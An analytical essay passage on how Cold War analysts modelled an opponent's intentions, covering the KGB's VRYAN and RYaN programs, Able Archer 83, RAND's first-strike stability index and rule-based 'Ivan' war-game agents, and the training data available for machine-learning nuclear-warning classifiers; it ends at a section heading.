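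Andropov's two possibilities were that America meant to strike and that it meant to coerce. Either would lead to a large American arms build-up and a falling score, so the likelihood ratio of a falling score between them is about 1, and the score could not help him choose. If an agent had photographed a signed American decision never to strike first, the analysts could have entered it as one element among 40,000. It would barely have moved the total, and under the premise a low total would still have meant danger. Some of the elements were reportedly political, and a few may have reflected how hostile Washington seemed, but the program would have combined them with the labour force and the currency reserves in a single measure of strength.

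The choice of elements was also doubtful. The Board never saw the list, but heard that it reflected the factors Soviet analysts considered decisive in the Second World War. Even in that war, superiority was a poor guide to who would attack, since Japan struck a much stronger United States in 1941. Labour and raw materials decide a four-year war of production, but a leader considering a nuclear first strike has to ask how many warheads the other side could fire in return. American simulations that approximated VRYAN suggested that after a surprise attack the Soviet Union could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads it needed for its wartime objectives. A Soviet planner would count that as failure, but it still means about 1,500 nuclear explosions, which no plausible American president would have accepted. Marshal Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, wrote in September 1983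 that the defending side would always keep enough weapons to do "unacceptable damage". He was accusing Washington of seeking a disarming strike, but his argument also gives a reason why superiority at 100 to 40 need not tempt anyone to try one.

The Board suspects the model appealed to Soviet leaders because it seemed to quantify a confusing situation and almost all of them had trained as engineers. This is plausible, but the Board offers no direct evidence of how any Politburo member used the monthly figure.

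### Project RYaN and its indicators

The Board uses the name VRYAN for both the computer model and a worldwide collection effort that began later. Historians usually call the collection effort Project RYaN, the same acronym without the word for "surprise". In May 1981 Andropov told a KGB conference that the new Reagan administration was actively preparing for war, and he made strategic military intelligence the agency's top priority. The computer model compared the strength of two countries, while officers and agents working on RYaN looked for signs that an attack was being prepared.

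How the two were connected is unclear. Simon Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, a history based largely on East European archives, argues that RYaN was far from operational in November 1983. He describes the computer as part of an unfinished research project, whereas the Board says it was running from 1979. Benjamin Fischer, a retired CIA officer commenting on the Stasi documents in Schaefer and colleagues' collection, concludes that the two services do not seem to have ranked their indicators or given them numerical weights, which is hard to reconcile with a program of 40,000 weighted elements. Miles and the Board may be describing different systems; Gordievsky reported a large computer model of the correlation of forces at the Ministry of Defence. The Board's informants may also have described a plan as though it were already working.

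The collection effort is better documented. In February 1983, KGB headquarters sent its London residency, the KGB station inside the embassy, a list of seven immediate and thirteen longer-term tasks. Officers were to find likely evacuation sites, check blood bank stocks, and watch the people who would take part in a nuclear decision. According to the directive, seven to ten days would pass between NATO's preliminary decision to attack and the strike, so headquarters believed there would be visible preparations.

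A fuller list survives in the KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984), which the Stasi's foreign intelligence service passed to a sister department that August. The list eventually contained 292 indicators. Miles gives examples: unusually full car parks at government buildings in Washington, several former presidents arriving in the city, officials abruptly leaving dinners and balls, troops receiving protective suits, blood drives, museums closing to evacuate their collections, assets being moved to Swiss banks, and the mass slaughter of livestock. The Board adds movements of jewellery and rare paintings.

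Intelligence services commonly use such lists. The CIA's *Study in Indications Methodology* describes an American list of 123 types of action that a communist state might take if it intended to go to war. Not all the Soviet indicators were foolish. Nate Jones, a nuclear historian who also comments in Schaefer and colleagues' collection, points out that RYaN's watchers had found two presidential aircraft equipped to operate during a nuclear war. He considers the full catalogue more rational than the shorter version Gordievsky had published.

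Fischer is more critical. The KGB and the Stasi wanted agents or documents that would reveal an American decision to launch, but a Stasi report of 1986 acknowledged that they had not succeeded. They relied instead on signs that people could see and count. Fischer thinks some of these came from mirror-imaging, the assumption that an opponent thinks and acts as one does oneself. The signs included stockpiling oil and slaughtering cattle, which the Warsaw Pact would do before a war. East German officers were also told to watch for prominent Westerners moving into secure accommodation, at a time when their own government was building bunkers for its elite.

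The list could therefore raise a false alarm or miss a real attack. Cattle are slaughtered and officials leave parties early for many reasons in peacetime. Fischer notes that a third of American strategic forces stood on permanent alert. A president who wanted complete surprise could have used those forces without preparations such as emptying museums, and most of the 292 indicators would not have changed.

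The KGB and the Stasi had well-placed agents at NATO headquarters, who supplied detailed knowledge of the alliance's alert procedures. NATO had designed its "crisis management" system to warn of a Warsaw Pact attack in time to mount a defence. The two services decided that the same system could also be used for an attack. On that assumption, even good evidence that NATO's intentions were defensive was consistent with the threat they were looking for.

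### How the tasking shaped the reports

An officer with a list of signs to find will usually find some of them. If each of the twenty tasks sent to London had a 10 per cent chance of producing something suspicious in an ordinary fortnight, two would look suspicious on average. If that chance rose to 50 per cent before an attack, and the signs were independent, an officer who reported only those two would lead headquarters to multiply the odds of an attack by 5 × 5, or 25. If he also reported that the other eighteen looked normal, headquarters would instead divide the odds by about 1,600, because each normal result multiplies them by 0.5/0.9.

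The KGB had a rule that might have prevented this. Its residencies in NATO countries had to report every two weeks even if they had nothing new, the first time it had demanded negative reports. But the London residency often failed to send them, according to the Board, while alarming items went through. In March 1984 the residency sent Moscow a top-priority cable, marked "of strategic importance", about a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an American base in England. An officer had taken the story from a British newspaper. A junior officer then sent a second urgent message after listening to a BBC report on cruise missiles. The residency also passed on a story about a local campaign for blood donors, which headquarters praised as especially interesting.

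None of the London officers who concentrated on this reporting believed an attack was close. Two complained to their chief that Moscow was mistaken, and felt the residency might be partly to blame for sending alarmist material to satisfy headquarters. Gordievsky called the process a vicious circle, in which Moscow asked for alarming information, became alarmed by what it received and asked for more. A report that London would have sent whether or not an attack was coming has a likelihood ratio of 1, so under Bayes' rule it should not change the estimated probability of an attack. Headquarters would have had trouble recognising such reports, because KGB practice was to omit specific sources. If three residencies sent the same newspaper story, it could have looked like three separate observations.

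According to the Board, the urgency had gone by the middle of 1984. The attack Moscow had expected for more than two years had not come, and headquarters was growing more interested in American technology. When the acting chief in London raised the subject with a senior friend in Moscow in January 1985, the reply was "a strong Russian expletive". Fischer objects that RYaN was expanding at this time, since the KGB created 300 posts for a new division to monitor the indicators. Both accounts could be right, because a large bureaucracy may keep growing after its staff have stopped believing in the threat. The division described American and NATO activity as essentially ordinary in its report for May 1988, and it was still producing monthly reports in April 1989.

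### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, that year's edition of an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised the release of nuclear weapons. In the scenario, Soviet forces had invaded Western Europe, and NATO struck East European cities and then launched an all-out nuclear attack. The 1983 exercise used new release procedures and included messages that moved imaginary forces from normal readiness through the stages of alert. In earlier years the exercise had begun at general alert.

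The Soviet military response was unusual. The Board lists more than 36 intelligence flights, the transport of nuclear weapons by helicopter to the units that would use them, and aircraft at 30 minutes' readiness around the clock. Air units suspended all flights except intelligence missions from 4 to 10 November, probably to have as many aircraft as possible available for combat. Gordon Barrass, a former member of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, had dated the exercise to 2 to 11 November, but a letter reprinted in Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 less frightening than many have claimed* (2017) corrects those dates using an American after-action report. By the corrected dates, the suspension began before the exercise, so it was a precaution against an event the Soviet side expected and not a reaction to anything NATO did during it.

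Jones finds several entries in the KGB's catalogue that match Able Archer and the larger series of manoeuvres around it. The United States flew 16,000 troops to Europe on radio-silent flights, participants put on protective suits, and headquarters sent orders for nuclear release in a new format. The surviving catalogue dates from a year later, so we cannot tell from it which signs the KGB was using in November 1983. But any rehearsal of nuclear release will produce such signs, much as NORAD's test software produced a convincing imitation of a Soviet raid in 1979.

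Soviet planners had also decided that a real attack might look just like an exercise. In Warsaw Pact war games, a surprise NATO attack always began from a large training manoeuvre. This was partly another case of mirror-imaging, since Soviet forces had themselves used exercises as cover when they invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968. Suppose a Soviet staff believed that half of all surprise attacks would begin during Able Archer. The exercise occupies five days in 365, so the odds of an attack on any of those days would be multiplied by 0.5/(5/365), or about 36. If the staff had put the chance of an attack in a tense autumn at one in 100,000 a day, it would raise that estimate to about one in 2,700 during the exercise. This is far too low to justify launching missiles, but it is above 0.01 per cent, the level at which starting bomber engines became worthwhile on the figures used earlier for the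 American bombers. A staff could therefore have readied its aircraft while thinking an attack very unlikely.

Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US air forces in Europe, saw the Soviet alert and told his side not to raise its readiness in response. If he had told it to do so, Soviet observers would have seen American forces actually move to a higher alert during a simulated one.

### The dispute over the war scare

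Historians argue over whether Soviet leaders in the early 1980s feared an American first strike and whether Able Archer nearly led them to launch one of their own, two claims that are often made together. The Board accepts the first claim. It also thinks at least some Soviet forces were preparing to pre-empt or answer a NATO strike, though it calls the depth of the concern "difficult to gauge" and acknowledges that American intelligence saw no large-scale mobilisation.

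Its best evidence is a pattern of expensive changes over several years. Before 1980, Soviet missile submarines on duty had to be able to launch within four hours. By some point between 1982 and 1985, they had to be able to launch within 20 minutes. In January 1983 the armed forces introduced a special readiness condition for a surprise attack already in progress. Soviet commanders also ordered many of the steps around Able Archer in secret. This secrecy counts against the view in the 1984 American estimates that the talk of war was propaganda, because a government that wants to frighten its opponent has little reason to hide such steps.

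Miles rejects the second claim and much of the first. He finds no sign in the available documents that Warsaw Pact leaders considered the possibility of a surprise attack under cover of the exercise, or a pre-emptive strike of their own. When the alliance's defence ministers met that November, they discussed a coming era of Western superiority, not an imminent attack. The Russian memoirs he surveys do not mention Able Archer, and consistently treat the Soviet shooting down of a Korean airliner in September 1983 as the most dangerous moment of the period. He argues that the link between Able Archer and RYaN rests on Gordievsky, who recalled urgent telegrams to London on 8 or 9 November but could not remember which day. The Board gives the same uncertain date for a telegram to the residencies, which suggests that it also relied on Gordievsky.

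Miles's case is strongest against the idea that RYaN raised the alarm. A month before the exercise, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told the Stasi that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken" about the project. The services were still debating which indicators to include and whether computers could evaluate them. Such an unfinished system would have been unlikely to cause a nuclear strike. But officers in London had already been collecting information for months, and their reports could have worried people in Moscow without passing through any computer. No RYaN report or VRYAN score for November 1983 has surfaced.

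The East German archives are also weak evidence of what the KGB believed in 1983. According to Jones, the Stasi did not begin collecting for RYaN in earnest until early 1985, so its files would contain little about an alarm in Moscow even if there had been one. Omissions from the memoirs are stronger evidence, because some of the memoirists would have taken part in any decision to strike. Sergei Akhromeyev, who became chief of the General Staff in 1984, does not mention Able Archer in his memoir. But the Board reports that he privately called war "imminent" that year, which suggests that Soviet leaders could have feared war in general without being particularly alarmed by the exercise.

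The evidence now available suggests that some Soviet commanders and intelligence chiefs probably took the possibility of a surprise attack seriously. The aircraft alert is roughly consistent with a belief that such an attack was unlikely but worth preparing for. Evidence that the leadership came close to ordering a strike is much weaker. The Russian records that could change this assessment, especially the KGB's, remain closed to most researchers.

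## Opponents written as payoffs and as rules

The KGB's program had no place to record what American leaders wanted from a war. A model built from payoffs records this by giving each outcome a number for its value to the opponent. It then predicts that he will choose the action with the highest expected value. A model built from rules lists what the opponent will conclude or do in each situation. Both kinds of model put the opponent's intentions in writing, so other people can dispute them.

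### The decision calculus

US Strategic Command's *Deterrence Operations Joint Operating Concept* of 2006 treats deterrence as an effort to influence an opponent's decision calculus. Planners estimate how he sees the benefits and costs of an action and the consequences of restraint (what he expects to happen if he doesn't act). They consider restraint separately because a leader who expects to be attacked or overthrown anyway may prefer a bad gamble to waiting.

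Let p be the opponent's own estimate of his chance of success, B his gain from success, L his loss from failure and R the value he places on restraint. He acts if

p × B − (1 − p) × L > R

Suppose an opponent thinks an attack has a 40 per cent chance of success, values success at 10 and expects to lose 20 if he fails. The expected value of attacking is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 20 = −8. If he values restraint at −5, he refrains. If fear of being struck first lowers the value of restraint to −12, he attacks, even though the expected value of attacking is still negative.

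Even a small fear of being struck first can change the leader's choice. If being struck first would be worth −40 to him, and restraint without an attack −5, then a probability q of being struck makes restraint worth −5 − 35q. That falls below −8, the value of acting, once q passes about 9 per cent, and reaches −12 at 20 per cent. If the other side tries to strengthen deterrence with new weapons that raise his loss from failure to 30, acting is worth −14, and he would hold back if restraint were still worth −12. But if the same weapons raise the probability he assigns to a first strike from 20 to 30 per cent, restraint falls to −15.5 and he attacks. The formula doesn't show how much fear a new weapon causes, so planners have to guess.

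They can't infer the other numbers from his behaviour either, because in peacetime they see only that he hasn't attacked. With the original figures and restraint at −5, he refrains as long as he values success at less than 17.5, so a leader who places no value on success behaves just like one who values it at 17. Their behaviour differs only when something changes. If the expected loss drops from 20 to 15, for example, the leader who values success at 17 attacks and the other still refrains. Decades without an attack are therefore weak evidence for any particular set of payoffs.

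### The first-strike stability index

RAND, a research organisation that worked extensively for the Pentagon, developed a narrower payoff model in the late 1980s. RAND's *First-Strike Stability*, which Glenn Kent and David Thaler wrote in 1989, defines its subject as a condition in which neither superpower perceives the other as motivated to strike first. The motive in question is one that the two nuclear forces themselves create during a crisis. The cost of a nuclear exchange to one side is usually written as

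C = D_own + λ × (1 − D_opp)

where D_own is the share of its own society and forces destroyed, D_opp is the share of the opponent's destroyed, and λ is how much it minds leaving the opponent undamaged, compared with suffering damage itself. The analyst calculates C for each side twice, once for striking first and once for striking second. The index is the product of the two ratios:

Index = (C_first / C_second) for the United States × (C_first / C_second) for the Soviet Union

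An index of 1 means that neither side gains by striking first, and the temptation to do so grows as the index falls towards zero. An invented example with two identical sides shows how the index responds to forces and to λ. When their forces are vulnerable, each side suffers 70 per cent damage and inflicts 90 per cent if it strikes first, but suffers 90 per cent and inflicts 70 per cent if it strikes second. When their forces are survivable, the 70 per cent figures rise to 88 per cent and the others stay at 90.

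| Weight on damaging the opponent (λ) | Index with vulnerable forces | Index with survivable forces |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.92 |

The formula assumes that each side wants to limit damage to itself and, if λ is above zero, to destroy the other. It leaves out territory, allies, the survival of a ruling party and the quarrel that caused the crisis. An analyst who gives both sides the same λ is also mirror-imaging, unless there is independent reason to think that Soviet and American leaders weigh destruction the same way.

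A larger omission is that the index compares striking first with striking second, while a leader in a crisis can also hope that nobody strikes. If q is the probability he gives to an enemy attack and P is the cost to him of a crisis that ends without one, he does better by striking first when

q > (C_first − P) / (C_second − P)

With vulnerable forces, λ at 0.3 and P at zero, he would have to be 74 per cent sure of an attack. If he expects to lose a conventional war, and perhaps his office, P might be 0.4, and the threshold drops to 56 per cent. The index is 0.54 in both cases. With survivable forces, the same change in P lowers the threshold only from 97 to 95 per cent. Survivable forces make it less important to know what the opponent wants, which is a good argument for them. The probability q depends partly on what he thinks the other side fears, which the index also omits.

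RAND's practical findings concern forces more than leaders. In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) saw no undue instability in the forces of the day. They warned that cutting numbers alone would do little for stability and might reduce it, because weapon types and basing matter more. For example, suppose each side has 100 silos, each holding one missile with ten warheads, and it takes two warheads to destroy a silo. An attacker can then destroy 100 missiles with 20. If both sides halve their forces, ten missiles can destroy 50, which is just as favourable to the attacker. With one warhead per missile, the attacker would need 200 missiles to destroy 100. Canavan's *Costs of Strikes Between Vulnerable Missile Forces* derives the costs of first and second strikes for forces with multiple-warhead missiles.

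Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, still judged first-strike stability robust, but found that nationwide missile defences would generally erode it if either superpower deployed them in competition with the other's offensive forces. A defence that can stop 200 warheads makes little difference against an attack of 2,000 but could stop most of the 250 that might survive a first strike, so it increases the advantage of attacking first.

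Paul Davis, who directed RAND's work on automated war games, thought such calculations gave too much weight to force structure. For *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* (1989), he wrote short stories that led plausibly to a first strike, compared them with psychological research on errors of judgement, and arranged the results in a fault tree. Most of the paths he found involved "desperation and fatalism rather than calculation or gamesmanship". A leader might conclude that total war was inevitable, or that the enemy was almost certain to strike first. Davis also expected leaders in a crisis to switch erratically between considering the best, the expected and the worst case. The index uses a single figure for the cost of going second, but a leader's estimate of that cost might change within an hour.

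Davis points out that a first strike could not save the country that launched it. A leader who understands this expects a roughly equally bad outcome whether he strikes first or second, so his ratio is close to 1. But governments might delegate some decisions to military commanders, who could judge success by whether they destroy their targets. For a commander who cares only about that, with the vulnerable forces above, striking first would leave 10 per cent of the enemy undamaged and striking second would leave 30 per cent. He would prefer to strike first once he thought an enemy attack 33 per cent likely, compared with 74 per cent for the leader who mostly fears damage to his own country. The forces are the same in both cases, so an index calculated for the wrong decision-maker can be badly misleading.

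### Building an Ivan

Modelers could use rules to represent such changes of mind. From the early 1980s RAND built an automated war game, later called the RAND Strategy Assessment System. *The RAND Strategy Assessment Center* (Davis and Winnefeld, 1983) describes replacing the human teams of a traditional game with decision models that follow rules of thumb. A Red Agent made Soviet decisions, a Blue Agent made American ones, and other programs handled third countries and the fighting. RAND intended the system for studies and war games, where analysts could overrule it, not for a command post. RAND's analysts called each version of the Soviet leadership an "Ivan" and each version of the American leadership a "Sam".

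In *A New Methodology for Modeling National Command Level Decisionmaking in War Games*, Davis, Bankes and Kahan (1986) give the fullest account of how they built a model of a Soviet leader. The analyst first chose a class of scenarios. In most of the early work, the war began with a Soviet invasion of Southwest Asia and might then spread to Europe and become nuclear, so the scenario settled who the aggressor was before anyone had described a Soviet leader. Davis and colleagues note that Soviet authors wrote about similar wars, except that the United States started them. They also warn that their framework did not deal well with a war in which both superpowers believed they were reacting to the other's aggression.

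A short essay about the leader came next. The essay on "Ivan K" describes a somewhat aggressive risk-taker who is contemptuous of the United States but thinks NATO would become aggressive and irrational if provoked. He dislikes nuclear war and does not intend to start a war in Europe. He would take Iran if he saw the chance, and then want more of the Persian Gulf. If he came to believe the West meant to dissolve the Soviet empire, he might aim to destroy the United States as a world power. One reviewer called this Ivan "mealy-mouthed" and unlike any real Soviet leader Americans would meet in a crisis, while others found him very realistic.

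The analyst then turned the essay into a checklist of 20 attributes. One is how easily the leader changes his view of the opponent, which can be rated rigid, conservative, Bayesian or ahistorical. In terms of Bayes' rule, a rigid leader assigns every signal a likelihood ratio of about 1, and an ahistorical leader may forget his prior. Other attributes cover his appetite for risk, his policy on using nuclear weapons and his commitment to defending various places. Ten describe how he perceives the opponent and both sides' allies, and these perceptions may be wrong.

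An opponent's attributes can conflict. *Characterizing the Temperaments of Red and Blue Agents* (Kahan, Schwabe and Davis, 1985) gives the example of a leader who is committed to defending a territory by nuclear means but also opposes using nuclear weapons first. The paper settles such conflicts by giving each attribute a priority rating. If the commitment ranks higher, the model tests a nuclear plan, and if the opposition to first use ranks higher, it tries the conventional plans first. In the early versions, though, the program did not use the attributes directly, and they only guided the people who wrote its rules.

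Decision trees came next, showing how the leader would see the main choices ahead of him. Ivan K's tree for Southwest Asia starts with the invasion of Iran and branches on whether the United States sends forces and whether they set up a "tripwire", a small force whose destruction would bring in a larger one. If there is no tripwire, he conquers Iran and negotiates a ceasefire. If there is one, he either negotiates a quick American withdrawal or attacks the tripwire with conventional or chemical weapons. He gives little thought to a real war in Europe at this point, but a second tree shows how he would fight one.

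The analyst also filled in a matrix of 17 levels of conflict, from preparations to invade Iran up to intercontinental nuclear war. Each row is the present level, each column is a level to which the leader might move, and each entry marks whether he would escalate, stay or step down. The analyst could leave the less important of the 289 cells blank at first. From all this he drew a few guiding principles. Under one of Ivan K's principles, escalation is acceptable as "probable preemption" when going second would be very damaging. This rule-based opponent therefore includes the idea behind Kent and Thaler's cost ratio as one of several reasons for attacking.

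### The rules

Only then did the analyst write the rules that the computer would follow. Davis and colleagues give a simple example:

If NATO-is-mobilizing Then Let Strategic-warning be Eur-gen-conv

"Eur-gen-conv" stands for general conventional war in Europe, so this Ivan takes NATO mobilisation as strategic warning of such a war. The rule is easy to read and easy to dispute, because NATO would mobilise before attacking the Soviet Union but also if it saw the Soviet Union preparing to attack, and the rule does not distinguish between the two cases. The KGB and the Stasi had the same difficulty with NATO's alert procedures. The rule also contains no probability, so it gives the same warning in a calm month as in a tense one unless the analyst adds rules to separate them.

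Other rules combine such judgements into broader ones. Ivan K's decisions depend mainly on his status in the war, his prospects, the risks and any warning of escalation. Each of these summarises more detailed variables, such as how far the army has advanced. One rule calculates his status in the main theatre from the army's progress and the ratio of Soviet to Western nuclear forces in Europe. If the army is advancing but the ratio has fallen to 0.9, the result is "losses". Someone who saw only that word might think the army was retreating. The rule includes a value judgement that a worse nuclear balance outweighs captured territory, but the next decision is based on a summary that omits it.

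### From an assessment to a war plan

The model runs when a lower command reports that the current war plan no longer fits events. It assesses the situation, adjusts its assumptions about the opponent, third countries and the course of combat, and projects what will happen if it continues on its current course. It then chooses an escalation limit, military objectives and a strategy, which lead to one of the war plans that analysts have written in advance. The model tests this plan in a simulated future, which RAND called a look-ahead. If the plan fails, the model tries another strategy, then other objectives, and only then a different level of escalation.

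The leader's beliefs about his enemy are expressed most directly in the step where he adjusts his assumptions. Davis and colleagues describe six imaginary American leaderships, called "Red's Blues", that an Ivan might think he faces. An illustrative table of rules shows how Ivan K could switch between them during a conventional war in Europe.

| What Ivan K observes | The American leadership he then assumes |
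|---|---|
| No warning of escalation, and more than ten days of war | Blue 1, who will not escalate and may back down |
| No warning of escalation, and a shorter war | The same as before |
| Warning of nuclear use in Europe, when he had assumed Blue 1 | Blue 3, who follows NATO's declared policy up to an all-out nuclear strike |
| Warning of nuclear use in Europe, when he had assumed any other Blue | The same as before |
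| Warning of anything worse | Blue 6, who is willing to strike first at almost any level |

After ten quiet days, Ivan K concludes that he faces the mildest opponent on the list, whatever he believed the day before. Bayes' rule would leave him less certain. Suppose he starts with a 60 per cent belief in Blue 1, 30 per cent in Blue 3 and 10 per cent in Blue 6, and thinks their chances of showing signs of escalation within ten days are 5, 40 and 80 per cent. Ten quiet days would raise his belief in Blue 1 to 74 per cent. The table omits the remaining 26 per cent probability that he faces one of the more dangerous leaderships. RAND planned to reduce this problem by testing war plans against both a best estimate and a worst case.

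In a look-ahead, the program simulates future moves using the assumed Blue instead of the real one. *Design for an Advanced Red Agent for the Rand Strategy Assessment Center* (Steeb and Gillogly, 1983) gives an example from an earlier design. Red considers a worldwide strike on American military targets. Its model of Blue predicts that Blue will launch its missiles before the warheads arrive, which would partly defeat the purpose of the strike. Red then revises the plan, adding an attack to blind the American early-warning system. The more firmly this Soviet leadership believes that the United States will launch on warning, the more reason it has to attack the warning system first.

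Red's model of Blue could contain its own model of Red, and so on without end. Davis and colleagues stopped the regress by having the imagined opponent decide by simpler rules, with no look-aheads. By default, the imagined Blue knows everything Red has done so far, and an analyst who wants Blue to miss or misread something must write that in as an exception. This was a reasonable simplification for a first version, but it means that when Ivan K moves his bombers as a precaution, the American leader in his projection sees exactly what he has moved. Whether that leader also understands why depends on the rules. The danger of an exercise like Able Archer was that the other side could misread both what was being done and why.

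### How RAND judged its Ivans

RAND built several Ivans because it did not know which was right. Davis and colleagues argue that specialists who disagree about Soviet behaviour can each have their own model instead of settling on one best estimate. Comparing the models may also show that two people who seemed to disagree about nuclear use actually disagree about how likely the situation is to arise. Keeping rival models is also a way to test each one, though the early reports used them mainly to clarify arguments.

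The programs resembled expert systems, a kind of AI in which programmers turn a specialist's knowledge into rules. A medical expert system can draw on doctors who have seen many patients recover or die. There had been very few superpower crises and no superpower wars, and Davis and colleagues acknowledge that "there exist no real experts" on the subject, since nobody could supply a reliable set of rules proven in a variety of such conflicts. They conclude that nobody could validate the models' predictions even in principle. Kahan and colleagues write that a leader's health or hours of sleep might matter as much as any attribute, and they do not claim that the results would be reliably predictive even if the picture of the leader's temperament were correct.

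One proposed check is to give a completed checklist to a specialist, ask him to describe the leader it implies, and compare his description with the original essay. A match would show that the checklist had preserved the essay's meaning, but both could still be wrong about the Kremlin. Steeb and Gillogly wanted the Red Agent's choices to agree with experts' judgement and with decisions that Soviet strategists had made in past conflicts, such as Hungary in 1956. Hungary provides evidence independent of the modellers' opinions, but there the Soviet army suppressed a revolt inside its own bloc while the United States stayed out. A model could therefore reproduce the decision perfectly and still be wrong about a war with NATO.

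RAND checked its prototypes by holding several seminar games. Small groups, some of whose members had long experience of war gaming or policymaking, talked through the decisions they might face in a superpower crisis. Davis and colleagues concluded that the prototypes went far towards capturing the issues these people considered important, a judgment they describe as "inherently and unabashedly subjective". This conclusion supports the choice of variables, such as warning, risk and the cohesion of alliances, but provides hardly any evidence about the values in the rules, such as whether ten quiet days should reassure a Soviet leader. By April 1986 nobody had used the models in an applied study, and the more rigorous comparison with human teams was still a plan.

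*Some Lessons Learned from Building Red Agents* (Davis, 1989), presented at a June 1988 workshop on playing the Soviet side in war games, gives two examples of what the builders learned. First, the discipline of writing rules changed basic perceptions of escalation and de-escalation under "flexible response", NATO's policy of meeting an attack with whatever level of force seemed necessary. Second, the choice of Soviet strategy proved critical to the analysis in simulations of a war in Central Europe. Most combat simulations had set that choice in their databases, where users were unlikely to vary it. Davis saw "enormous, even revolutionary, potential" in the Red Agents, but he was assessing his own project, and both lessons concern how Western analysts reasoned. The lessons are still useful, because an analyst who discovers that a result depends on one assumption about Soviet strategy knows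 what to ask the intelligence services.

Davis also saw a possible use in real crises. If modellers could anticipate the dangerous ideas that lead to a first strike, staffs could prepare displays and checklists to counter them. A display might remind a leader that his country would be destroyed whether he struck first or second. This use seems the easier of the two to justify, because it would depend less on predicting the opponent correctly than on preventing a known error in one's own reasoning.

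### What each form leaves open to inspection

A payoff model is small enough to check by hand. In the decision-calculus example, a reviewer can see that the opponent would attack if he put his chance of success above 50 per cent rather than at 40, and can ask the intelligence staff how confident the opponent is. The reviewer can also try every plausible value of λ and see whether a recommendation changes. But a figure such as −12 for restraint may combine fear of attack, domestic pressure and wounded pride, and the total does not show how much each contributes. The reviewer also sees only the actions that the analyst listed. If the opponent could send a secret message or put half his bombers on alert, but the model includes only attack and restraint, adjusting the payoffs will not reveal the omission.

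Rules make more of the reasoning visible than payoffs do. A specialist on Soviet politics can object to a rule about NATO mobilisation without knowing any mathematics, and RAND designed a programming language, Rand-Abel, partly so that such people could read and change the code. The program also logged the reasons for its decisions. Rules can also represent a leader who ignores evidence, fixes on one idea or changes his aims halfway through a war, which a fixed set of payoffs cannot do.

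The difficulty is the number of rules. Each prototype ran to about 4,000 lines. If status in the main theatre has five possible values, and status elsewhere, prospects and risks have three each, there are 135 combinations at every level of conflict and 2,295 across all 17 levels. Analysts condensed the tables by letting one line cover many cases. The computer uses the first line that fits, so changing the order of the lines can change a decision. No line states the leader's overall aims. Davis and colleagues say that his grand strategy is implicit in the rules and that the author has to keep them consistent. A reviewer can agree with every rule and still not notice that together they describe a leader who will never accept a ceasefire.

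The two kinds of model handle a false alarm differently. Suppose American bomber crews start their engines because of a faulty chip, and Soviet intelligence reports it. In a payoff model, the analyst has to decide how far the report raises the Soviet leader's fear of being struck, and with the figures used earlier the outcome changes at about 9 per cent. A reviewer can find that number and dispute it. In a rule-based model, the report either counts as warning of escalation or it doesn't. If it does, Ivan K may switch in a single step from assuming a mild American opponent to assuming a much more dangerous one. A reviewer can find that rule too, but only if he thinks to look for it. Most of RAND's early work assumed a war that began with a Soviet invasion, so reviewers had little reason to test a false alarm.

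## What training data can teach about an opponent's intentions

Anyone who disputes one of RAND's rules can find the line and change it. In a machine-learning system, the assumptions about the opponent come from examples rather than written rules. Developers collect cases, label each one (for example, "attack" or "exercise") and run a training program that adjusts the system's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The finished system is a classifier, which gives a new case a label and usually a score between 0 and 1. No two states have ever exchanged nuclear strikes, so developers have to use other data to train a classifier to recognise the start of such a war.

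### Substitutes for a nuclear war

| Source of examples | What it records | Assumption about the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Missile tests | Heat, speed and path of real missiles | He will attack with weapons he has tested, on similar paths |
| Exercises | Forces rehearsing for war | He would fight as he practises |
| Peacetime movements | Years of routine activity | His preparations for an attack would look different from his routine |
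| Simulated attacks | Events that a program generates | He would attack as the program's designers expect |
| War-game records | Choices of people who play him | He would choose as the players do |
| Crisis datasets | Past confrontations, coded by researchers | He would react as other leaders did |
| Doctrine | What his armed forces write about war | He means what his manuals say and would follow them in a crisis |

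Most real data come from peacetime. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut et al., 2023), a study for the US State Department, points out that crises and wars are rare and seldom alike, and that the same act can mean different things in different circumstances. In peacetime, a massive cyberattack might seem to warrant a nuclear response. In a war that has already killed thousands, an opponent who chooses a cyberattack over a missile strike may be trying to de-escalate. A system trained on peacetime data could recommend responding to that cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

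Peacetime movements are useful for warning only if an attack needs visible preparation. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* criticises American nuclear forces for assuming a slow build-up to war, and partly blames this assumption for the complacent training of warning operators. A classifier that looks for mobilisation relies on the same assumption.

How a classifier interprets military exercises depends heavily on how its training data labels them. A Soviet dataset could label NATO's Able Archer 83 exercise as harmless activity, because no attack followed, or as an example of how NATO would release its nuclear weapons. A classifier trained with the first label would tend to dismiss an attack that began under cover of an exercise, while one trained with the second might raise an alarm every November, when NATO held the exercise.

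War games at least contain decisions to use nuclear weapons. In his master's thesis, *Machine Learning Systems in Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Architecture* (2019), Falcone expects developers to train nuclear systems on war-game data because they have little else, and he sees three sources of bias. Players may choose differently when nobody will die. The red team may not think like Chinese or Russian leaders, or its superiors may not let it. As far as Falcone could establish, someone other than the president has always played the president's role. His example of the second bias is Millennium Challenge 2002, an American game about a war in the Middle East. The red commander, Paul Van Riper, decimated the American force with unconventional tactics. The organisers restarted the game and, according to a press report that Falcone quotes, scripted almost all of it so that the United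 States would win. A classifier trained on the restarted game would learn from an opponent whom the organisers had barred from doing anything unexpected.

Falcone also cites a count by the political scientist Reid Pauly, who found nuclear use in two of 26 strategic war games. No president used nuclear weapons in the Cold War, so Falcone expects data from such games to exaggerate the chance of nuclear use. The comparison is rough because a game usually starts in a crisis, while most years have no crisis.

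A crisis dataset has the reverse problem, because no crisis in it ended in nuclear war. If it held 60 crises between nuclear-armed states and each had carried a 5 per cent risk of nuclear war, there would still be about one chance in 20 that none of them would end in one. Developers therefore have to train the system to predict something milder, such as the outbreak of conventional war, and assume that nuclear war has the same causes.

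### Who decides what the opponent intended

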